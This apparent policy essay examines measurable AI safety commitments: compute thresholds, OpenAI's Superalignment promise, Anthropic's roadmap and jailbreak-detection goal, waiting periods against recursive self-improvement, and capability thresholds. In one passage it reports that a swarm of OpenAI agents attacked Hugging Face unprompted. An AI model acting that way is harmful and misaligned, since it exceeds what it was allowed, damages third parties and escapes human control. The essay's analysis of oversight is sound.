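Lawmakers expected the thresholds to become outdated. The EU AI Act instructs the Commission to amend the Act's threshold, without a new law, when technology makes that necessary. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to $10^{26}$. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among those priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions in SB 53.

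A threshold could also move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest model, and Hooker prefers a percentile of the models released each year. Both would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But if the largest training run grew tenfold, the one-tenth rule would exempt models it had covered before, even though they were no safer. A percentile has a similar flaw, since it selects the same share of models whether all or none are dangerous.

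Governments can also combine compute with other criteria. The European Act lets the Commission consider a model's parameter count, training data and test results, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a risky model below the compute threshold. Hooker would replace the single number with an index of several measures. These approaches make it harder for developers to avoid regulation by adjusting one figure, but also harder for them to predict whether they are covered, and officials would have to decide how to weight each measure. Thresholds based on dangerous capabilities are closer to the actual concern, but they depend on tests that developers can run only after a model exists.

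Another option is to regulate the company instead of the model. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed placing duties on companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development. Such a rule would still cover a developer that switched from building larger models to improving their reasoning, as well as risks that arise inside the company before a release. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size such as the number of employees, which could miss a small but influential developer like DeepSeek and catch a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI.

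California and New York have partly adopted the idea by adding the $500 million revenue test, but revenue is a poor guide to what a young AI company can build. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a model above $10^{26}$ operations while its revenue was below $500 million, California would not require it to publish a safety framework. A test based on AI spending would cover the company, though regulators would have to decide which of Google's or Amazon's costs count as AI research.

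## Dated safety promises by AI companies and governments

A few companies and governments have promised to make AI safer by a particular date, whereas compute thresholds only determine which developers have extra duties. In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave itself four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. That is the closest AI safety has come to Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing, but OpenAI disbanded the team responsible after ten months.

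### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Alignment here means getting an AI system to follow human intentions. Companies relied heavily on people to rate a model's answers, which stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it solve the rest of the problem. The researchers would test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected the worst faults.

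OpenAI put its test of success in a footnote. Solving the problem would include producing evidence and arguments that "convince the machine learning and safety community" that it had been solved. This left the judgment to people outside the company, which few later promises have done. But a research community doesn't decide such questions by vote and has no agreed standard of proof, and its members disagreed about how hard the problem was. OpenAI's team had no numerical threshold comparable to the FDA's 50% efficacy standard for Covid-19 vaccines.

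The promise did include a number for resources. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the problem over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing a source, that the company never told the team how to calculate this share. The table shows three ways to read the promise, supposing OpenAI had secured 50,000 chips.

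| Reading | Chips in the first year | Total over four years (chip-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 5% every year | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 500 | 10,000 |

A team with 500 chips in the first year would be on schedule under the last reading and 95% short under the first.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn anonymously that it never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike had already written publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved the remaining members to other work. The team had published some research, including experiments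 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

Kennedy's target helped NASA defend its budget for years, whereas the Superalignment team had to compete with the rest of OpenAI for chips every quarter. Outsiders learned that the team was short of chips only when Leike resigned and wrote about it. A published schedule, such as a minimum number of chips for each quarter, would have shown the shortfall much earlier.

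### Anthropic's interpretability goal

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set a goal for interpretability methods to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Researchers use these methods to study the computations inside a model instead of judging it only by its answers.

This goal is closer to a measurable objective than OpenAI's was, but nobody can calculate what share of a model's problems a method detects without knowing how many there are. Researchers can get a partial answer by planting problems. Amodei described an exercise in which one team trained a problem into a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some using interpretability tools. If such teams found 18 of 20 planted problems, their detection rate would be 90%, but only for the kinds of problem that somebody had thought to plant.

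Interpretability has since become part of Anthropic's routine testing. In October 2026 the company reported that interpretability evidence appeared in all its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The update gave no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the methods find most problems. Amodei also didn't specify whether "by 2027" meant the beginning or the end of the year.

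### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic published its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding, dated goals, in February 2026. In the same policy revision, it dropped its commitment to pause development under certain conditions, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the roadmap as one of the additions meant to compensate for this. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will be a "forcing function" that gets departments to coordinate, much as Kennedy hoped the Moon landing would organize people's efforts.

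The table combines the current roadmap with Anthropic's *Previous goals*. All the results are the company's own judgments.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Began two |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Published a framework dated June |
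| Complete the first stage of both security projects | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May for one of them | "Broadly achieved" |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Publish a proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open in the October roadmap |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
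| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Publish a framework for targeting the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The jailbreak goal came closest to a real test. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find one. Its goal was an internal method that could match all of those people together. Anthropic compared its automated system with them on eight questions about biological weapons, using each of three generations of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had weeks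 or months.

The comparison with human results gives Anthropic's claim unusually good support, because the company could not set that standard itself. But Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result. The reported comparison also covered only biological weapons, while the original goal included chemical ones. And a better search for jailbreaks doesn't show how many remain or how many an attacker would need.

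Anthropic did worse on its alignment goal. It promised to check a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution of its AI model, Claude, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It ran the check, found nothing beyond what its existing reviews were already catching, and stopped running it routinely. The data may have been sound, or the check may have been too weak to find the problems. Planting some bad examples in the sample would have helped show which was true. Anthropic also tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended.

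On 19 October the company retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. It retained its promise to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on them, but set no new date for improving alignment. Dropping a poor target can be sensible, and Locke and Latham's advice to use learning goals for complex tasks may apply. But the roadmap's remaining dates concern security, misuse, monitoring and policy, which leaves alignment, the hardest part of the problem, with the least specific goal.

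Outsiders cannot check some of the other goals because Anthropic has redacted parts of the roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees and the board can see the full version. The goal for a framework on pace is weak for a different reason, which is that Anthropic can meet it by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. (Its separate ideas for a waiting period and a training delay belong with other proposals to limit the pace of AI development.) The public record of changes is a strength because readers can see when Anthropic postponed or dropped a goal and what reason it gave, which they could not do for OpenAI's 20% commitment.

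### Why capability goals are easier to state

OpenAI has been more specific about what its systems should be able to do. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that it might "totally fail".

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that the system had needed human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The definition allows this because it doesn't limit how much help the system may receive. OpenAI built the system, wrote the definition and took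 the measurements, so its announcement was not an independent check. The 2028 goal will have the same weakness unless the company lets somebody else judge whether it has been met.

Capability goals are easier to state than safety goals because a developer can prove a capability by demonstrating it, and the time a person would need for the same task provides a natural scale. A claim that a system is safe covers everything it might do, including in situations nobody has tested. If an AI agent attempts 1,000 research tasks, completes 600, and breaks into another company's network during one, its 60% success rate might meet a capability goal, but the break-in would disprove a claim that it never attacks anyone. A tester who checked only 100 of the tasks at random would have a 90% chance of missing the break-in.

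Companies also have a commercial reason to measure capabilities well, because customers pay for them. OpenAI's 2028 goal resembles one half of the Superalignment plan, building an AI system that does research. The other half, producing evidence that people could trust the system, is much harder to express as a number and a date.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary. It sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance,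 according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks criticized the pact's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies wrote that they "believe" each firm "should" adopt the controls. The official argued that a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. By law, the committee's own agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

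The companies made more specific promises on 3 December, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 they are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for setting up internal controls, according to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, which is weaker wording than the rest.

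An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but this only measures procedure. If the auditor started on 30 December and found a dangerous fault on 2 January, the company would still have met its deadline. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord also doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could meet the same deadline with very different audits. The milestones could still be useful, because AI companies will need independent auditors before anyone can trust a more ambitious target. England's hospitals and ambulance services misreported waiting times partly because nobody systematically checked their data. The usefulness of the milestones depends largely on whether the auditors can choose what to test and publish what they find.

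### The call for red lines

More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI are never acceptable, and to enforce that agreement. Their examples included giving AI control over nuclear weapons and allowing AI systems to copy themselves without permission.

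Governments are very unlikely to meet the deadline. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI crosses "defined capability thresholds", but they did not define the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", a period that ends almost eleven months after the campaigners' deadline (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*,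 2026).

The call shares a weakness with the 1.5 °C goal, because it sets a goal for all governments together but assigns no specific task to any one of them. It also lets governments choose the red lines, so they could meet the deadline by banning only things that nobody wants to do.

### How the promises compare with Kennedy's

The table scores each promise on the five parts of a measurable objective.

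| Promise | Quantity | Level | Date | Responsible party | Independent judge | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | None | "Solved" | July 2027 | OpenAI | Loosely, the research community | Safety |
| Superalignment's computing power | Share of compute | 20% | Four years, no schedule | OpenAI | None | Resources |
| Interpretability | Share of problems detected | "Most" | 2027 | Anthropic | None | Ability to find faults |
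| Roadmap's jailbreak goal | Jailbreaks found | At least as good as outside participants | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic | None | Ability to find faults |
| Roadmap's alignment goal | None | None | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic | None | Mostly procedure |
| Research intern | Length of task | A few days | September 2026 | OpenAI | None | Capability |
| December 2026 milestones | Steps completed | Five | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | The six companies | None | Procedure |
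| Red Lines call | None | An enforceable agreement | End of 2026 | All governments together | None | Procedure |

Only Superalignment aimed directly at safety, and it did not specify a measurable quantity. The two goals about finding faults are better proxies for safety than the procedural ones, since a developer has to find a fault before it can fix it. But a company could meet both goals and still release a model with known faults. None of the promises sets a limit on how much harm AI systems may cause or how often they may fail.

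### Proposals for a crash programme

Several writers have proposed a government programme on the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) proposes that the government bring the leading companies together in secure data centres, make them cooperate on safety research, and give outside scientists access to large models. The government would also spend several billion dollars training models more powerful than companies could afford, to discover their dangers early. Hammond accepted that this might create a superintelligence by accident. The original Manhattan Project had an obvious endpoint, a bomb that exploded, but Hammond gave no number or date by which to judge whether his project had produced enough knowledge.

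*We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), by the economist Sebastien Laye, set a target of building an AI system that could compress ten years of AI progress into one. Laye was certain that the right coordination could achieve this within a year. This is a capability goal, and reaching it could make the safety problem more urgent. In Operation Warp Speed, the FDA decided whether a vaccine was safe and effective, but the government tests Laye proposed would check only whether the system had reached the target.

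*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* adopts Apollo's method but not its deadline. Developers would have to meet defined safety criteria at each level of capability before moving to the next, and an independent body could stop them. Outside evaluators would get at least 60 business days with each frontier model, three times the minimum that the essay attributes to the European Union's code of practice. Compliance with this minimum is easy to check, but it doesn't show what the evaluators found. The essay also overstates Apollo's caution by claiming that NASA skipped no step, although all-up testing of the Saturn V skipped several.

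Smaller projects are easier to measure. *The Launch Sequence* (Institute for Progress, 2025) collects proposals for ambitious AI projects, including one to remove a common class of security flaw from critical open-source software and another to protect American AI systems from theft or sabotage by foreign governments. Project staff could count how much of the software they had repaired, and independent testers could try to break into both the software and the AI companies. Success would make some attacks harder but would not show that an AI system was aligned.

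## Proposals to limit the pace of AI development

A crash programme would try to speed up safety research. In 2026 people inside the leading AI companies began to propose instead slowing the improvement of AI models until safety research can catch up. Their proposals use measures of time, speed or capability rather than of safety itself. These people worry mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

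Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress recount that in July more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Fist and Khan complain that the word "pacing" is vague.

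In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for companies to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about later dangers from the weak models of that time. Now he thought that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, though this target is a length of time rather than a result the research has to reach.

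*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier in general. The proposal for speed limits included a figure in days.

### The waiting period

Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to make later models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the loop of models improving later models from running out of control and give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

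Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure suggests Anthropic used the time, but it doesn't measure how serious the issues were or how many remain.

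A simple model shows when a waiting period matters. Suppose AI systems could build a successor in a fixed number of days, and each successor had to wait before starting the next. The table shows how many generations would fit into a year.

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
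| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Even the longest wait removes only about a third of the generations if a successor takes six months to build, but it removes 99% of them if a successor takes a day. The rule would therefore cause little delay while development is slow and have its largest effect in the runaway case that Amodei fears. But it doesn't limit how much each generation improves. These figures also depend on research stopping during the wait, whereas in practice people and older AI models would continue it.

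Anthropic's schedule shows the difference between a 14-day wait and a 90-day one. The company finished training three unreleased models, the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A 14-day wait would have let Anthropic use the first model in its research by mid-August at the latest, while a 90-day wait would have delayed that until October, by which time the third model was finished or about to be.

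### What a number of days leaves open

A number of days is much easier to verify than alignment. An inspector needs only two dates, the day training ended and the day the model first worked on a successor, but both are in the company's internal records. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The article accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, in a document where false statements carry legal risk.

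Embedded evaluators could check the dates. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such evaluators the same access as employees, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that neither has fully delivered it, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

A company could also manipulate the dates. English emergency departments sometimes started the four-hour clock late, but an AI company would want to start its clock early. It could do this by declaring a model finished and then continuing to improve it. It could also use an unfinished version for research before training officially ended.

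A law would have to define which models must wait. Anthropic's rule covers models that advance the frontier. If a law covered only models that gained at least 10 points on a capability index, a company could make four improvements of 3 points each and never wait. If it covered every update, companies would have to wait after trivial repairs. A waiting period set in days therefore still needs a measure of capability.

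The exemption for safety work is useful because it lets a company use its best model for safety, but not for capabilities, during the wait. However, the two kinds of work overlap. A tool that finds mistakes in training code may prevent a dangerous fault and also make the next model more capable. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work.

### Measuring the rate of progress

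A government could instead measure how quickly models improve and act when the rate passes a limit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, designed such a limit for automated AI research, alongside a threshold for cyberattacks based on expected harm. They started from what three companies had already written in their safety policies:

- Anthropic's threshold is twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, if automation is a plausible cause.
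- OpenAI's is a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.
- Google DeepMind's is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number.

They propose that the threshold for all three companies be a model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. They took this from OpenAI's version, reading "several months" as three. A model has to be more advanced to cross this threshold than to cross Anthropic's, so they treat it as the minimum that all three companies have implicitly accepted. They also calculate that both thresholds give the same amount of extra progress. A company that moves at double speed for a year makes 24 months of normal progress, and one that moves at five times normal speed for three months makes 15 months of progress, so each gains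 12 months.

A long, steady acceleration would cross Anthropic's threshold but not the common one. A company that moved at twice the normal rate for three years would end up three years ahead of the trend without ever reaching five times the normal rate.

Anterola and colleagues measure the rate in three steps. They first quantify progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. They also considered the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, as measured by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. But METR had too few tasks left that the best models couldn't do.

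The second step is to set a baseline by fitting a line through a company's past scores and calling its slope $r_0$. The baseline period has to stay fixed, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. If the speed of progress doubled every year and officials always compared it with the year before, they would find a ratio of two each time, even after three years, when progress would be eight times as fast as at the start.

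For the third step, they compare a company's latest frontier model with an earlier one that is at least three months older. With $C$ for a model's score and $t$ for its release date, the rate of progress is

$$r = \frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}}}$$

and the company has crossed the threshold if $r/r_0 \ge 5$.

They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only two months old, so they measured the gain from Opus 4.5 instead. The score had risen from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. For the baseline, they used two older Claude models instead of a fitted line. The score rose from 122 to 138 in the 357 days between those models, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below the threshold of five. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175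 to cross it.

Anterola and colleagues warn that they could read these scores only approximately. If all four were wrong by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4, which doesn't change the answer. The ratio depends more on the release date. If Anthropic had held Mythos back for another 134 days, the measured ratio would have halved to 1.33, although the model would have been just as capable and could have worked on its successor in the meantime. Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company, but companies do not always publish it.

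The measure also lags, because a model's contribution to research appears only in the scores of its successors. A jump in the score doesn't show that AI caused it, since the company may have bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for every other risk. This is a good defense of a threshold that triggers precautions, but a weaker defense of a rule specifically against automated research.

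### How uncertain the measured rate is

METR made the most detailed attempt to measure this rate inside a company. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff, and reported on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the pace had about doubled, but thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty.

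Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is double the expected rate, and METR's interval extends well above and below it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Someone who trusted the lower half of the interval could reasonably disagree.

The answer also depends on which models one counts. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. Fist and Khan note that Epoch's own index, which outsiders can follow, showed no recent acceleration as of August. METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow.

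Other researchers cannot easily check METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Water companies and hospitals can publish their figures without making lead poisoning or long waits more likely, but if McCandlish is right, publishing an AI company's figures could sometimes speed up AI development. A limit on the rate of progress would then need judges who can see confidential data.

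Estimates from staff and from AI models are even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which tracks how far AI has taken over the company's research, relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If a new model rates AI's contribution to the same work higher than the previous model did, the index will rise even though the research hasn't changed. Human raters could check for this by rating a random sample of the same tasks.

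### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on how capable models may become, whatever the speed at which they get there. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests measuring this with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over $n$ tokens is

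$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

A lower number is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. The table converts Pachocki's figures into such probabilities, assuming he uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
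| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent internal model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. This has an advantage over a waiting period, which ends on a set day whether or not anyone has learned how to make the model safer. But he did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

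He also concedes that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 in OpenAI's published results, although almost three years separated them. In those years OpenAI improved its models mainly by training them to reason. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

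Companies measure perplexity on different texts, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. A developer near the limit could choose a text that its model predicts badly. No one knows the lowest possible score, because part of any text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but a fifth if it is 0.3.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become, and for proof of sufficient safeguards before a company passes each threshold. They wrote that the first threshold should concern whether people can still monitor the models. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they didn't say who would verify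 compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's plan is stricter on enforcement, since public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release.

### Thresholds for a later slowdown

Fist and Khan propose preparing for a slowdown without starting one yet. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If companies reached that level, the government would give them incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research, defences against AI attacks, and wider use of existing AI. Fist and Khan argue that concrete thresholds could help people with opposite forecasts agree. Someone who expects automation to stall gives up little by accepting a limit they think nobody will reach.

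However, they have not proposed a number for the threshold, and choosing one is the hard part. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls on companies to publish much more about how far they have automated research, but would make disclosure compulsory only for matters such as risk management and incidents. Companies could therefore withhold some of the information officials would need to set the threshold.

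### Objections and replies

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's approach is too weak. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", and he worries that companies could write the required risk reports and pass the required tests without becoming safer. Anthropic's own delay is less than a quarter of the shortest delay Amodei wants for everyone. Amodei replies that even a short delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. He rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would still reject a pause if every country took part.

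Others think the plan would give too much power to large companies and to officials. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that regulation for firms with large legal teams would let those firms write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei does not explain how to control the regulators. A waiting period would not burden most small companies, because they do not train frontier models, but it would burden a new company that was about to catch up. The power to extend the wait would also give an agency considerable influence over individual firms.

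The objection about China depends on how large the American lead is. Amodei estimates that it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese companies did not wait and each 90-day wait delayed American progress by its full length, two to four waits would use up the lead. The real loss would be smaller because research with older models would continue. Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger and doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier much further if they caught up. Neither can be sure, but a law could reduce the risk by letting officials shorten the wait if the lead shrank.

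A slowdown could also delay medical and scientific benefits, which Amodei himself expects to be enormous. Fist and Khan reply that a limit on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could use the same staff and chips to apply existing models in other fields. Companies could do this, but a waiting period alone gives them no reason to. They could instead spend the 90 days preparing a larger training run.

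## Measures of danger and safety in AI systems

A waiting period can give people time to study a model, but it doesn't measure whether the model is dangerous. Developers and outside researchers have tried to measure that more directly by testing what a model could help an attacker do, scoring how it behaves, counting incidents, and writing structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Any of these could give AI safety a target if the result tracked real harm and someone other than the developer could check it.

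### What the companies count as dangerous

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described capabilities that they think call for stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compared the descriptions that the companies published between April 2025 and April 2026.

| Company | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | Lower: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Upper: significant help to expert-backed teams, with possible damage far beyond Covid-19 |
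| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help to people with low to medium resources to add expected harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws. Critical: does this against many well-defended critical systems without human help | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work itself |

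These are all trigger thresholds, but they are based on different things. DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on harm and OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic wrote in its earlier policy that cyberattacks might pose serious risks but that the right threshold was unclear, and it dropped the category in its February 2026 policy.

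The difference mattered two months later. In one test, a model has 100 million tokens to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated the model High and restricted access to some of its abilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, but this result triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily, but outsiders had no written threshold to hold it to.

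Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold that a model would cross by completing the whole attack, which no model had done before 2026. An outside tester could check this, and the British government's AI Security Institute already runs the test. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, they would require the lower end of the statistical range around the success rate to be above zero, but with the method they chose, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The result therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as the model's skill, and Anterola and colleagues are right to want testers to fix that number in advance.

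Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A result of 2 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Models do better with more tokens, and researchers have not found a point where the improvement stops, so a model that always fails with 100 million tokens might succeed for an attacker who pays for more.

### Expected harm

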